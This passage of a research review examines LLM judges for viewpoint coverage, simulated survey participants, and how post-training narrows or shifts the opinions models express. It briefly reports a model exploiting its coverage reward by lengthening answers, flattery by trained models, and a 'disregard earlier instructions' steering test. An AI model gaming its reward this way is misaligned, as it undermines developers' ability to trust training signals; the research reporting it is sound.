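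A score is circular when it depends on the thing it should test. The best-known case is favouritism, where a judge favours models from its own family. Models from one developer tend to share training data and methods, and a judge may prefer answers that resemble its own. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies that found such a preference, but not every judge shows it. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026), GPT-5.4 marked answers for qualities such as helpfulness and clarity. It gave its own answers an average of 4.58 and those of a much smaller model 4.73.

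A judge's knowledge also matters when the judge is a language model that writes the list of views an answer should contain, because a view it doesn't know can never count as missing. Suppose people hold five views on whether children should look after their parents in old age. Some think children owe it to their parents, some that each child should be free to choose, some that the state should provide the care, and some that it depends on how the parents behaved. A fifth group believes care is a religious duty, whatever the parents were like.

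A model's answer presents four of the five views people hold on a question, leaving out the religious one. The judge, trained on similar text, lists the same four views and gives the answer a perfect coverage score of 4/4, although it covers only 4/5 of people's views. An answer that included all five would also score 4/4, so the benchmark couldn't show that it was better. If the judge also measured validity, the fuller answer would score lower on that measure, at 4/5, because the religious view isn't on the judge's list.

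Evaluation is circular in another way when the judge imitates the people whose views are at issue. A researcher gives the judge a profile of a person and asks whether that person would feel represented. But models often exaggerate the differences between groups and understate the differences within them. If the judge relies on a stereotype to simulate a conservative Christian, it may approve an answer that repeats the stereotype, even if that answer would annoy a real conservative Christian.

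Finally, a developer can train a model against an automated score and then use the same score, or a similar one, to show that the training worked. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, including answers that the judge scores too highly by mistake. For example, if the judge counts vague statements as matches for specific views, training can make the model vaguer.

### OvertonBench's automated judge

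To score models without repeating their human study, Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict how each participant would rate an answer from 1 to 5. They gave it the participant's written view on the question and the participant's ratings of the other seven models' answers. They ran each prediction three times, averaged the results and calculated coverage in the usual way. Because of the cost, they did this only for the 15 political questions.

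This design limits circularity. The opinion groups come from people's votes, so the judge can't decide which views exist, and it doesn't have to guess a person's opinion from their age and party. In a pilot test on 250 ratings, Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong by an average of 1.38 points when it had only a person's demographics, 1.05 points with only their written view, and 0.59 points with only their other ratings. But the judge works best on questions for which people have already rated several answers. It can help to score a new model on old questions, but a new question needs new human ratings.

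In the full study, the judge's mean error was 0.66 points, only about 6 per cent lower than the 0.70 obtained by averaging a person's seven other ratings. That average doesn't use the answer being rated. It does well because some people give high ratings to almost everything and others give low ones. Knowing this helps predict a rating, but it doesn't help tell which model covers more views, which is the benchmark's purpose.

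A small error can also change a coverage score. Each political question had about 60 participants and an average of 9.6 opinion groups, so a typical group had about six people. If a group's real ratings average 3.8 but the judge's predictions average 4.1, the predictions cross the threshold of 4, and the group's view counts as covered when it wasn't. Random errors partly cancel within a group, but errors in the same direction do not, and the figure of 0.66 doesn't distinguish between them.

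The paper's main result is a rank correlation of 0.88 between the human scores and the judge's. A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. To get this figure, the researchers replaced one model's human ratings with the judge's predictions, kept the human ratings for the other seven models, and reranked all eight. They did this for each model in turn and averaged the correlations.

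Under this procedure, seven of the eight models keep their human ratings, so their order relative to each other can't change. By this reference's calculation, even moving the worst model to first place would leave a correlation of 0.33. Putting each replaced model in a random position would give 0.84 on average, so 0.88 is only slightly better than chance.

The paper also gives each model's predicted score beside its human one, with these results (ranks added in brackets):

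| | Score from human ratings | Score from the judge's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.358 (1) | 0.299 (2) |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.309 (2) | 0.262 (4) |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.289 (3) | 0.226 (6) |
| Gemma 3-27B | 0.282 (4) | 0.292 (3) |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.268 (5) | 0.197 (8) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.261 (6) | 0.254 (5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.226 (7) | 0.329 (1) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.219 (8) | 0.224 (7) |

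Claude 3.7 Sonnet moves from seventh place to first. By this reference's calculation, the rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.26, or 0.68 without Claude. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the judge systematically overrated Claude's coverage.

The 0.26 is only a rough guide because the predicted scores were not produced as a single ranking. Each comes from a separate regression in which the other seven models kept their human ratings. The human ranking is also uncertain. With 15 questions, only o4-mini and DeepSeek V3 differed from the average by more than chance would easily explain, so a second group of people might well have ranked the models differently too. The fairest test would compare the judge's agreement with people to the agreement between two separate groups of people.

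Poole-Dayan and colleagues recommend using the judge as a first filter. A developer would use it to choose four to six promising versions of a model, then test those with people. This is more defensible than using it for a final ranking. The judge's top four included three of the four models ranked highest by people's ratings, while a random four would include two on average. But versions of one model probably differ less than these eight models do, which would make them harder to rank.

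The judge shows little sign of favouring Google's models. It gave Google's Gemma 3-27B almost the same score as people did. When the researchers used it to score three newer models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro received 0.188, well below GPT-5.1 at 0.327 and Grok-4 at 0.348. But people didn't rate the newer models' answers, so they might have scored Gemini 3 Pro even lower.

The researchers also tested whether the judge was less accurate for some people than for others. They found no clear difference by sex or ethnicity. The mean error did differ by political party (p = 0.004), but party explained only 0.15 per cent of the variation in errors. The paper doesn't give the error for each party, so it isn't clear whose ratings the judge predicted worst.

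Even errors of equal size wouldn't guarantee equal treatment. A judge could be off by 0.6 points for both Democrats and Republicans while overestimating how well answers represent one party and underestimating it for the other.

### Testing simulated people against real ones

OvertonBench gave its judge real ratings, but many researchers give a simulator only a person's profile. PRISM-X tests this approach well because each simulated person had a real counterpart who did the same tasks. It measured which models people preferred, not whether they felt represented, but either way the simulator has to predict how a particular person would react to an answer.

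Kirk and colleagues ran the experiment in September 2025 with the 530 returning participants, who came from 52 countries. Each person compared four models without knowing which was which:

- **Standard:** the ordinary Llama 3.1-8B assistant.
- **Pooled:** the same assistant after more training on all the PRISM ratings together.
- **Personalised:** an assistant trained on the same ratings, which also learned a short numerical code for each person's preferences.
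- **Prompted:** a standard 8- or 70-billion-parameter Llama assistant with a description of the person in its prompt.

Participants held conversations in PRISM's original three areas and a fourth, their own emotional wellbeing. In each area, they wrote an opening message and chose the best of four models' responses. They then talked to all four models side by side for at least two minutes before ranking them and rating them from 0 to 100. The study collected 8,473 conversations.

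| | Chosen as the best first response | Final rating compared with the standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.8 points |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 points |
| Standard | 22.0% | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 points |

People clearly preferred the models trained on PRISM, but adapting a model to the individual added little. Training on people who want contradictory things did not produce a model that suited nobody. The prompted model did worse than the standard one largely because its responses were shorter. Kirk and colleagues caution that they used small models and simple prompts, and that prompting probably works better with stronger models.

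People also rewarded traits other than fit with their values. Each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of their choosing a first response by 1.57, and the models trained on PRISM wrote longer responses. Those models were also more flattering and behaved more like a friend, and people rated responses with these traits higher even after the researchers adjusted for length. A judge that predicted human preferences perfectly would reproduce these biases.

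GPT-4o simulated each participant. Its instructions included the participant's demographics, values and wishes for how an AI should behave. In one version, it read the participant's four conversations and ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations with the models before ranking them.

Both versions matched people's overall preferences closely. In the version that read real conversations, the estimated popularity of the four models had a correlation of 0.99 with the human results, although the top two models were reversed. In the version that held its own conversations, the correlation was 0.98. This was not a demanding test, because there were only four models to compare and the gaps between some of them were large.

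The simulations were much worse at predicting individuals:

| | Identified the person's favourite | Agreement with the person's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation reading real conversations | 40.1% | 0.22 |
| Simulation holding its own conversations | 32.3% | 0.11 |
| The person's own consistency | 68.8% | 0.57 |
| Random guessing | 25% | 0 |

The agreement measure, Kendall's τ, is the share of pairs of models in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. A value of 0.22 means that the simulation put about 61 per cent of pairs in the right order, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For the consistency figures, the researchers compared each person's ranking with the order implied by that person's own ratings. People aren't entirely consistent, so these figures give a more realistic ceiling than perfect agreement.

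A simulation can predict individuals poorly and still get the overall result right, because small advantages over guessing add up across 1,855 comparisons and many individual errors cancel out. Coverage depends on the average rating within each opinion group, and errors cancel out less in groups with only a few members. Getting an overall ranking right is therefore weak evidence that a simulator could measure coverage.

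The simulated rankings also depended heavily on the order in which the models appeared. When the simulated people held their own conversations, they ranked the first model best 44.9 per cent of the time and the last model best only 7.2 per cent of the time. Real people ranked the first model best 24.1 per cent of the time and the last 28.6 per cent. The researchers had randomised the order, so this bias cancelled out in the overall results. If they had always shown the models in the same order, the bias could have decided the ranking.

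Simulated people also chose different subjects from real people, favouring general policy debates such as universal basic income, remote work and work–life balance. Only real people raised subjects such as abortion, Israel–Palestine, immigration to the UK and events after GPT-4o's training data ended. A benchmark that took its questions from simulated people could therefore leave out some of the subjects people disagree about most.

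The simulated people's messages varied much less from person to person than the real people's in all four areas, especially emotional wellbeing. Real people often wrote short, informal messages with mistakes, while the simulated people wrote polished messages and repeated details from their profiles. On a scale of 1 to 10, the simulated people averaged 3.4 for flattering the model, compared with 1.2 for the real people.

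The models in turn took clearer positions with simulated people than with real people, scoring 1.25 points higher on a 10-point scale of opinionatedness. With real people, flattery from the user tended to lead to more flattery from the model, but with simulated people it led to less. A researcher who used the simulation to measure how models handle contested questions would have measured behaviour that real users don't see.

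GPT-5.4 scored the traits in these comparisons, so the exact figures depend on another judge model. The judge gave similar scores in repeated runs, but it may still have been wrong. GPT-4o is also old, and Kirk and colleagues note that newer simulators use more advanced methods than a simple profile. Better simulators may well close some of these gaps, but their developers would need to show this with a similar comparison to real people.

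### Can judges stay neutral when people disagree?

Radharapu and colleagues tested whether models that give balanced answers are also balanced judges. They collected about 900 questions with two defensible answers, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. They tested five older models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

When the models answered a question themselves, they could agree, disagree or call it debatable. As judges, they read two short arguments for opposite sides, both written by another copy of the same model, and chose the better one or declared a tie. In another test, the judge scored each argument separately, and equal scores counted as neutral. Two copies of a model also debated for three rounds, and a third copy picked the winner.

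All five models were less neutral overall when they compared two arguments than when they answered the question themselves. When they scored the arguments separately, the models became less neutral about matters of taste, public controversies and unsolved scientific questions, but more neutral about ambiguous language. How often a judge declared a tie depended little on which models were debating.

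Radharapu and colleagues go somewhat further than their evidence when they conclude that the neutrality of models' answers may be only a facade. The judges had to consider qualities such as accuracy and depth, and one argument can be better than another even when both conclusions are reasonable. The researchers' own reading of the transcripts suggests that reasoning and presentation influenced the judges more than which side an argument took. The neutrality of the models' answers also depended on the format, since GPT-4o often picked a side when the prompt didn't offer a neutral option.

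On questions with human data, the more decisive judges were further from the human split of opinion. This was almost inevitable, because the researchers chose questions on which people were fairly evenly divided.

The results still give a practical reason not to measure coverage by asking a judge which answer is better. A narrower question, such as whether an answer presents a particular view in terms its holders would accept, leaves less room for the judge's own preferences. Even people find it hard to decide which answer is more pluralistic. In *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues, 2025), annotators made this comparison for pairs of answers to health dilemmas. Their agreement was 0.378 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, so even a good judge would have no clear human standard to match.

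### Training a model on automated coverage

Fu and colleagues used automated coverage as a training reward. They started with the Value Kaleidoscope dataset, also called ValuePrism, which contains lists of values written by a language model and reviewed by people. Another model, Qwen3-14B, helped remove duplicates and wrote extra perspectives for situations that had too few. People then checked the additions, and the resulting dataset had about 30,800 situations with at least five perspectives each.

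During training, the model wrote a list of perspectives followed by a summary. A small text-similarity model matched the listed perspectives one to one with the reference perspectives, accepting only pairs above a similarity threshold. Coverage was the share of reference perspectives with a match. The reward gave up to 1.5 points for coverage, 0.3 for avoiding repetition and 0.2 for format. The training method, GRPO, sampled several answers to each prompt and made those with above-average rewards more likely.

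The researchers then ran two tests on the models. Their own test used situations from the same dataset, with a separate entailment model as the scorer. The other was an adjusted version of OvertonBench, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge.

| | Own test (average score) | Adjusted OvertonBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, told to give several perspectives | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B after coverage training | 47.2 | 0.428 |
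| GPT-OSS-20B, told to give several perspectives | 34.0 | 0.421 |
| GPT-5.4, told to give several perspectives | 39.2 | 0.441 |

The trained 8-billion-parameter model easily beat GPT-5.4 on the researchers' own test, but that lead disappeared on OvertonBench, where the opinion groups came from people. The model had probably learned, in part, what counts as a perspective in the researchers' dataset. Using a different scorer doesn't remove that advantage, because the training and test lists came from the same source.

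The training did teach the model something more general, since its OvertonBench score rose from 0.337 to 0.428. But both scores came from an automated judge, and nobody asked people whether the trained model's answers represented them better.

The model in the study also exploited its reward. When the researchers left out the reward for avoiding repetition, the answers kept growing after about 20 training steps, apparently because more text gave the model more chances to match a reference perspective. Restoring that reward kept the length stable without reducing coverage. A missing view may be harder to spot than excess length. If no reference list contains a certain religious view, an answer gets no reward for including it, so the training does not encourage the model to keep it.

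### Checks that break the circle

The strongest check is to ask people who hold each view to rate a sample of the answers the judge scored. The sample should include answers from new models and from any model trained on an automated score. For models trained this way, the questions and views should also come from a source not used in the training. Researchers will usually have to recruit people with rare views deliberately, because a random sample of people as large as OvertonBench's can easily miss them.

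Using judges from several developers can expose favouritism, since each judge may rank its own family higher than the others do. But agreement between judges doesn't show that they are right. In the example about elderly parents, three judges could all leave out the religious view. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, discuss a study in which several judge models applied rules from an Anthropic constitution and disagreed in 85 per cent of the scenarios about what would benefit humanity. They argue that such disagreement can reflect several reasonable readings of a rule, and that full agreement might have been more worrying because it would have suggested a consensus that doesn't exist. It makes sense for people to review the cases on which judges disagree, and some of those on which they agree.

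Researchers can also test whether a judge detects missing views by taking an answer that holders of six views have all accepted and deleting each view in turn, leaving the other five. The judge should lower the coverage score from 1.0 to 0.83 each time. Researchers could also replace a view with a vague or insulting version of it. If the judge detects nearly every deletion of a common view but only half the deletions of rare ones, its scores will often miss the omissions that matter most to minorities. To test a judge that writes its own list of views, researchers can collect views from people, withhold them from the judge, and count how many appear on its list.

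Finally, researchers should report the judge's error for each viewpoint and not only for each party or demographic group, since people in one party may hold different views on a question. They should also report whether the judge's predictions were too high or too low. Suppose an answer gets an average rating of 3.7 from one opinion group and 4.3 from another, while the judge predicts 4.2 and 3.8. Its error is 0.5 points for each group, which is smaller than OvertonBench's mean error for individuals. The judge correctly finds that the answer covers one of the two views, but it misidentifies which one.

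## Does post-training narrow the views a model expresses?

There is a theoretical reason to expect that it does. Pretraining rewards a model for matching how often people say things, while most post-training rewards it for giving the preferred answer. In their roadmap for pluralistic alignment, Sorensen and colleagues rest this argument on cross-entropy, the loss that pretraining minimises. At each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose people writing online about car-free streets split 50/30/20 over three positions. A model that gives these positions the probabilities $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ has an average loss of

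$$L = -0.5\ln q_1 - 0.3\ln q_2 - 0.2\ln q_3.$$

If three answers appear in the training data in a 50/30/20 split, a model's cross-entropy loss is lowest, at 1.03, when its probabilities match that split. With probabilities of 95/4/1, the loss is 1.91. When trained on a reward instead, the model gets the most reward by giving whichever answer raters preferred, and only the penalty for diverging from the base model encourages it to give the other answers their share.

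This argument concerns the people whose writing ended up in the training text, not the general public. It also fits supervised fine-tuning badly. Fine-tuning minimises the same loss as pretraining, so it should also match frequencies, but those in the example answers, which a few annotators or another model may have written.

### The 2024 comparison and the flat-answer objection

Sorensen and colleagues tested the idea on 741 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and a 120-item personality test. For six pairs of base and post-trained models, they measured how far the probabilities each model gave to the answer options were from people's answers. The post-trained model was further away in 23 of 24 comparisons. The Jensen–Shannon distance from Japanese respondents rose from 0.33 to 0.51 for Gemma 7B and from 0.40 to 0.55 for LLaMA2 13B. The exception was GPT-3 on the personality test, where the distance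 fell from 0.60 to 0.44. OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 models by then, so the researchers couldn't confirm that the post-trained model they tested was made from the base model they compared it with.

All of these models are now obsolete, but the comparison has a problem that would affect newer ones too. A base model can score well even if its answers are unrelated to public opinion. If the population splits 50/30/20 over three options, a model that answers at random gives each option a third, and its total variation distance is only 0.17. A model that puts 95/4/1 on the same options ranks them correctly, but its distance is 0.45. Post-training could therefore lead a model to favor the most popular answer and still make its score worse. Random answers lose this advantage when most people agree. If the population splits 95/4/1, the random model's distance is 0.62.

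Sorensen and colleagues ran a control in which they kept each model's probabilities but shuffled them among the answer options. This preserves the spread of the answers exactly but destroys their content.

| | Gemma 7B, before | Gemma 7B, after | LLaMA2 13B, before | LLaMA2 13B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from Japanese respondents | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Distance after shuffling | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
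| Spread of answers (entropy) | 1.40 | 0.81 | 1.19 | 0.51 |

Shuffling made every model worse by 0.10 to 0.13, so the original answers did carry some information about what people think. Some of that information may be trivial. Options such as "depends on the situation" usually come last and attract few people, so a model that favours A and B scores better simply by avoiding them. But shuffling hardly changed the gap between the base model and the assistant, which went from 0.18 to 0.16 for Gemma and from 0.15 to 0.17 for LLaMA2. Most of that gap would therefore have appeared even in models that knew nothing about Japan.

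Entropy is 0 when a model always gives the same answer and rises as its answers spread out. The entropy row shows that Gemma's spread was closer to the Japanese respondents' average of 0.96 after post-training, although its distance from them grew. These measures penalize a model only slightly for spreading its answers too widely, but heavily for concentrating them on the wrong ones.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, found that base models' survey answers can carry almost no information about their views. They gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a US Census Bureau survey that covers matters such as sex, health insurance and income. The models tended to favour whichever option was labelled A. Depending on the order of the options in the question about sex, GPT-2 could appear to represent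 a mostly female or a mostly male population.

To remove this bias, the researchers averaged each model's answers over many orderings of the options. The base models then gave nearly equal probability to every option on every question, even when most Americans give the same answer. Post-trained models varied more from question to question, but their answers were not consistently closer to the census. Post-training clearly helped only among the largest models. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but on 19 of the 25 questions its answers were still closer to equal probabilities than to the census.

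Flat answers can also make a model appear to represent some groups better than others. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models seemed most aligned with whichever groups were most evenly divided, in both opinion polls and the census. In the Pew polls, people over 65 are the least evenly divided age group, and widowed people are the least evenly divided marital group. Santurkar and colleagues had found that models represent both groups poorly, but that result may be due more to how these groups' answers are distributed than to the models.

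The census questions are an odd test of values, since a language model has no sex or health insurance, and spreading its answers evenly across the options is arguably sensible. Averaging over different orderings of the options can also hide how concentrated a model's answers are. If a model always picks option A, it gives the same answer every time within any one ordering, but the average makes its answers look evenly spread.

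### What remains of the finding

If the objection is right, base models should do best where people disagree and post-trained models where people agree. *SimBench* found this pattern when it compared the two directly. Whether a test shows post-training moving models away from "the public" therefore depends partly on how many of its questions are divisive.

On such tests, newer models show the same gap. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 on seven datasets, most of them distributions of human answers. The post-trained version was further from the target distribution in 20 of 21 comparisons. On GlobalOpinionQA, the Jensen–Shannon divergence rose from 0.094 to 0.270 for Gemma and from 0.108 to 0.163 for Llama. The researchers attribute much of this to the post-trained models' answers being more concentrated. The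 comparison also favored the base models somewhat, because about half of their probability went to text that wasn't a valid answer, and the researchers rescaled the rest before comparing it with people's answers.

Predicting individuals' answers is a better test, because a flatter distribution doesn't raise accuracy. Sorensen and colleagues showed each model some of one person's answers to the World Values Survey and asked it to predict the next. Gemma's accuracy fell from 42.1 per cent before post-training to 40.4 per cent after, and the other two models lost 0.5 and 2.2 points. The post-trained models were also surer of their guesses, though they were no more accurate. The average gap between Gemma's confidence and its accuracy grew from about 1.5 percentage points to about 22, while Llama's grew only from 1.2 to 2.4.

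A model that puts 95 per cent of its probability on the leading answer still fails at distributional pluralism, because it will rarely express the other answers, whatever it has learned about how many people hold them. Post-training seems to preserve what the model learned, since assistants describe the spread of opinion fairly well when a researcher asks them for percentages.

### Several views in one longer answer

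Less variation between samples might not matter much if each answer contains more. Lake and colleagues argue that this largely explains the apparent loss of diversity in Llama 2. They say post-training removes irrelevant and unhelpful material and combines into one answer what the base model would have spread over several. Part of their evidence is that the assistant tends to present both sides of a controversial question.

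They also checked whether the assistant's answers left out useful content that the base model's answers included. For 50 open-ended questions, such as who the greatest woman in history was, they compared five answers from the base model with one from the assistant. GPT-4 rated from 1 to 5 how fully the assistant's answer covered the content of the base model's answer, and separately rated how helpful the base model's answer was. Base model answers that contained something the assistant's answer lacked were usually rated unhelpful.

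In a third experiment, the researchers left the base model's weights unchanged and put three example questions and answers in its prompt. On the controversial questions, its average helpfulness score rose from 2.21 to 4.00 and its answers grew from 37 words to 203. The answers also became more alike, though not as alike as the assistant's. Some of the variety in a base model's answers therefore seems to come from uncertainty about what kind of text to write, which a few examples are enough to remove.

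I find the direction of this result more convincing than the conclusion that little of value was lost. The models date from 2023 and had 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged helpfulness, and it may well mark down an unpopular opinion that a base model expresses bluntly in two sentences. Two sides are also far fewer than the seven or eight groups that OvertonBench found on a typical question. Some questions don't need even two sides, such as the dataset's question about whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark, where a balanced answer is no improvement.

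Karouzos and colleagues found that the effect of removing bad answers varies between tasks with checkable answers. When they looked only at correct answers, about 83 per cent of the loss in variation remained on a test of following precise instructions, but only 38 per cent remained on a set of programming problems. The rest of the loss came from making fewer kinds of mistake. Nobody can divide the 78 per cent loss on PRISM prompts in this way, because contested questions have no answer key.

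### Where in training the change happens

The Olmo 3 models make it possible to follow variation through each stage. Karouzos and colleagues averaged the changes over 15 tasks, as a percentage of the base model's variation in meaning:

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Direct preference optimization | Reinforcement learning | Variation left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
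| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think version learned from two other models' answers and lost most of its variation at once. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model and trained on examples from several sources, which restored some of the variation. Preference training then removed much of that gain. The researchers conclude that the breadth of the examples matters at least as much as the method. Hiding the Think model's reasoning did not restore the variation, so the format of its answers wasn't the cause.

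The models in the bottom row kept their variety partly because they weren't trained to be general assistants, so the result is less encouraging than it looks. They were trained directly on rewards for tasks such as mathematics and code, and their stories were no better than the base model's.

Other studies also find that much of the change comes early, but they don't attribute it to a single training stage. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) found that answers to open-ended queries were already strikingly similar after supervised fine-tuning. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured how many continuations a model treats as plausible when it writes stories. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, fine-tuning lowered this number by 42.3 per cent and preference training by 20.5 per cent. In the 13-billion-parameter version, preference training lowered it more than fine-tuning did, by 25.6 per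 cent compared with 14.9 per cent.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) directly tracked the opinions models express, which the figures above do not measure. The researchers selected 550 questions about values from PRISM, on 11 topics such as immigration and abortion, and had Llama 3 and Qwen3 models answer each one five times at many points in training. GPT-4o judged how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of its judgements and agreed with 92 per cent.

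Supervised fine-tuning quickly set the models' stances. The team fine-tuned the same base models on either WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, a set of model-written instructions and answers. On immigration, WildChat raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama's probability of a neutral stance by 0.38, and most of the change came in the first tenth of training. Alpaca barely changed neutrality but raised support by 0.15. Both shifts were towards the most common stance in the training data, as 72 per cent of the relevant WildChat answers were neutral and 67 per cent of the Alpaca ones were supportive. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so they may be setting a model's opinions without meaning to.

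Preference training then changed the stances much less with two popular datasets: HH-RLHF, in which people chose the better answer, and UltraFeedback, in which a language model did. But on UltraFeedback, one method still raised support on climate change by 0.27, more than two-thirds of the largest shift on immigration.

Bhatia and colleagues suspected that the preference data contained little to learn, because the better and worse answers mostly differ in style or length and take much the same stance. To check, they had a model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, then trained with one side always marked as better. Direct preference optimization raised support on immigration by 0.53 when the model already leaned that way. When the training favoured opposition, the model moved only part of the way towards it. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm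 for RLHF, changed support by at most 0.02 because it penalises departures from the fine-tuned model, though a weaker penalty allowed larger shifts.

Preference training can change a model's opinions, but ordinary preference data often contains little that would change them. This is evidence about when in training a stance forms, and only indirect evidence about the range of views a model expresses. A "neutral" answer could lay out every position or decline to discuss any of them, and Bhatia and colleagues link WildChat's neutrality to GPT-3.5's tendency to refuse.

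### Does training exaggerate the mixture it is given?

A model could follow its examples and still end up more one-sided than they are. In October 2026, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested this with mixtures of opinion that they controlled. They took OpinionQA questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers, and rewrote each question in 25 ways. They then built 11 training sets in which one group's answers made up 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 per cent of the examples. If a trained model gives the first group's answer to $n_1$ questions and the second group's to $n_2$, its agreement score is

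$$\text{Agr} = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}.$$

If 70 per cent of the examples reflect Democrats' answers, a score of 0.70 means the model reproduces the mixture, and a score of 0.85 means it exaggerates the Democratic share by 0.15. The researchers trained three base models in five ways. All five began with supervised fine-tuning, and four continued with direct preference optimization, GRPO or both.

Every route exaggerated the imbalance on questions that the training had covered. The exaggeration remained when the researchers used the full probabilities instead of only the top answer, so the scoring does not fully explain it. Top-answer scoring can exaggerate an imbalance because a model that gives Democrats' answers a 70 per cent probability on every question would have them as its top answer every time. The exaggeration also appeared after supervised fine-tuning alone, which is hard to reconcile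 with the theory that the fine-tuning loss rewards matching frequencies. The routes that ended in GRPO exaggerated least. When the models reasoned before answering, their scores stayed close to the mixture.

On questions the training hadn't covered, models still moved towards the more common opinions, but less strongly. This shift levelled off once one group supplied more than about 70 per cent of the examples. Adding ordinary training data to the opinion examples didn't remove the exaggeration. The study can't show what happens to a third view, because every example came from one of two majorities.

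Liu and colleagues also tried to undo an existing preference in Llama 3.1. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced set of examples worked regardless of the model's starting preference. Direct preference optimization on a balanced set changed models' preferences little, and strongly one-sided models needed a clear majority of opposing examples. In some training sequences that included GRPO, no mix of examples restored balance.

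A preference can spread even through data that contains no opinions. The researchers had one-sided models answer 5,000 questions about mathematics, general knowledge or common sense, then trained smaller models on the answers. In every combination they tried, the smaller models picked up some of the original preference. A developer who trains a model on another model's answers could therefore pass on that model's leanings, even after removing every political question.

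### Can post-trained models still take another view?

Two models with the same default opinions can differ greatly in how easily a prompt changes them. Liu and colleagues told models to disregard earlier instructions and choose the opposing group's answer. Models that were balanced after each of two training stages switched on 58 per cent of the questions where a switch was possible. Models that were one-sided after the first stage but just as balanced after the second switched on only 5 to 7 per cent. Some of this resistance may be welcome, because the instruction resembles an attack that developers want models to resist, but it would also affect a person who sincerely wants the other view.

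Dierking and colleagues tested whether models that can't be steered towards a value are unable or unwilling to express it. They trained models towards one cultural value, then showed them pairs of answers and asked which one expressed the opposite value. On most questions where steering failed, the models also chose the wrong answer, so refusal explains only a small share of the failures. The problem grew with more training or a weaker penalty for diverging from the base model. It also appeared on questions about work and family, which the researchers had kept out of the training. However, all of the training examples favoured one side, which is much more extreme than a commercial assistant's training.

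Ordinary post-training seems to have a similar but milder effect, since it makes models worse at adapting to a person's earlier answers. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that it gives models expectations too strong for a few examples to override, perhaps because so many training tasks have one right answer. Their remedy, spectrum tuning, trains models on tasks without a single right answer. They collected more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including individuals' survey answers, and presented each as a description followed by many outputs from the same source in random order. The model learns only from predicting the outputs. It does best by spreading probability realistically across the possible outputs at first, when it has seen only the description, and then adjusting to the outputs it has seen.

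On new datasets, spectrum-tuned models matched human and other target distributions better than their base models in 10 of 21 comparisons, equally well in 10 and worse in one. They put over 90 per cent of their probability on valid answers, so this result depends less on rescaling. When given only a description of an open-ended task and asked for 100 answers, the tuned Gemma produced about 40 different valid ones, compared with 6 from the usual assistant. The tuned models did worse than ordinary assistants on general ability tests, so they aren't a direct replacement.

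The most informative result on narrowing comes from a side experiment in which the researchers applied spectrum tuning to models that had already been through ordinary post-training. The models' average divergence from the target distributions fell from 0.228 to 0.069, the same as when the tuning started from base models. About 39,000 training sequences were enough to reverse most of whatever ordinary post-training had done to these models.

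Dierking and colleagues propose preventing the loss by changing the reward instead. A developer chooses a target share $q(s)$ for each perspective $s$, and the training penalises departures from it. If ordinary RLHF would give perspective $s$ a share of $p(s)$, the best policy under the new objective gives it

$$p^*(s) \propto p(s)^{1-\alpha}\, q(s)^{\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1 and grows with the strength of the penalty. If ordinary training would produce a split of 95 to 5 and the target is 50 to 50, $\alpha = 0.5$ gives about 81 to 19. The mix of answers within each perspective stays as it was. In a first small trial, the method pushed a model towards one side of a rewarded value while bringing its opinions on a different value closer to their target. The trial didn't test whether people found either perspective well expressed.

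### Which kinds of narrowing are real

The fall in variation across samples is the best established of the four. It appears in many models and under several measures, and its size depends heavily on the examples used in fine-tuning. It is not known how much of the variation lost on contested questions consists of opinions worth keeping.

On divisive questions, the probabilities that post-trained models assign to answer options also match the public's answers less closely than base models' probabilities do. I would call this overconfidence, since the evenly spread probabilities of base models were never good evidence that they represented anyone. On questions where people largely agree, post-training can bring a model's answers closer to theirs.

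The before-and-after evidence suggests that post-training increases the number of views in a single answer. Llama 2 argued one side before post-training and presented two afterward. But this evidence comes from one small, old model and an automated judge. A convincing test would ask people to rate a base model's answers alongside an assistant's, whereas OvertonBench had them rate only assistants' answers.

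Steerability declines both in ordinary models learning from examples and in models that researchers deliberately trained to be one-sided. Researchers have repaired this loss more clearly than any other, which suggests that post-training preserves much of a base model's range but makes it harder to elicit.

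## Does a model that supervises its own training become narrower?

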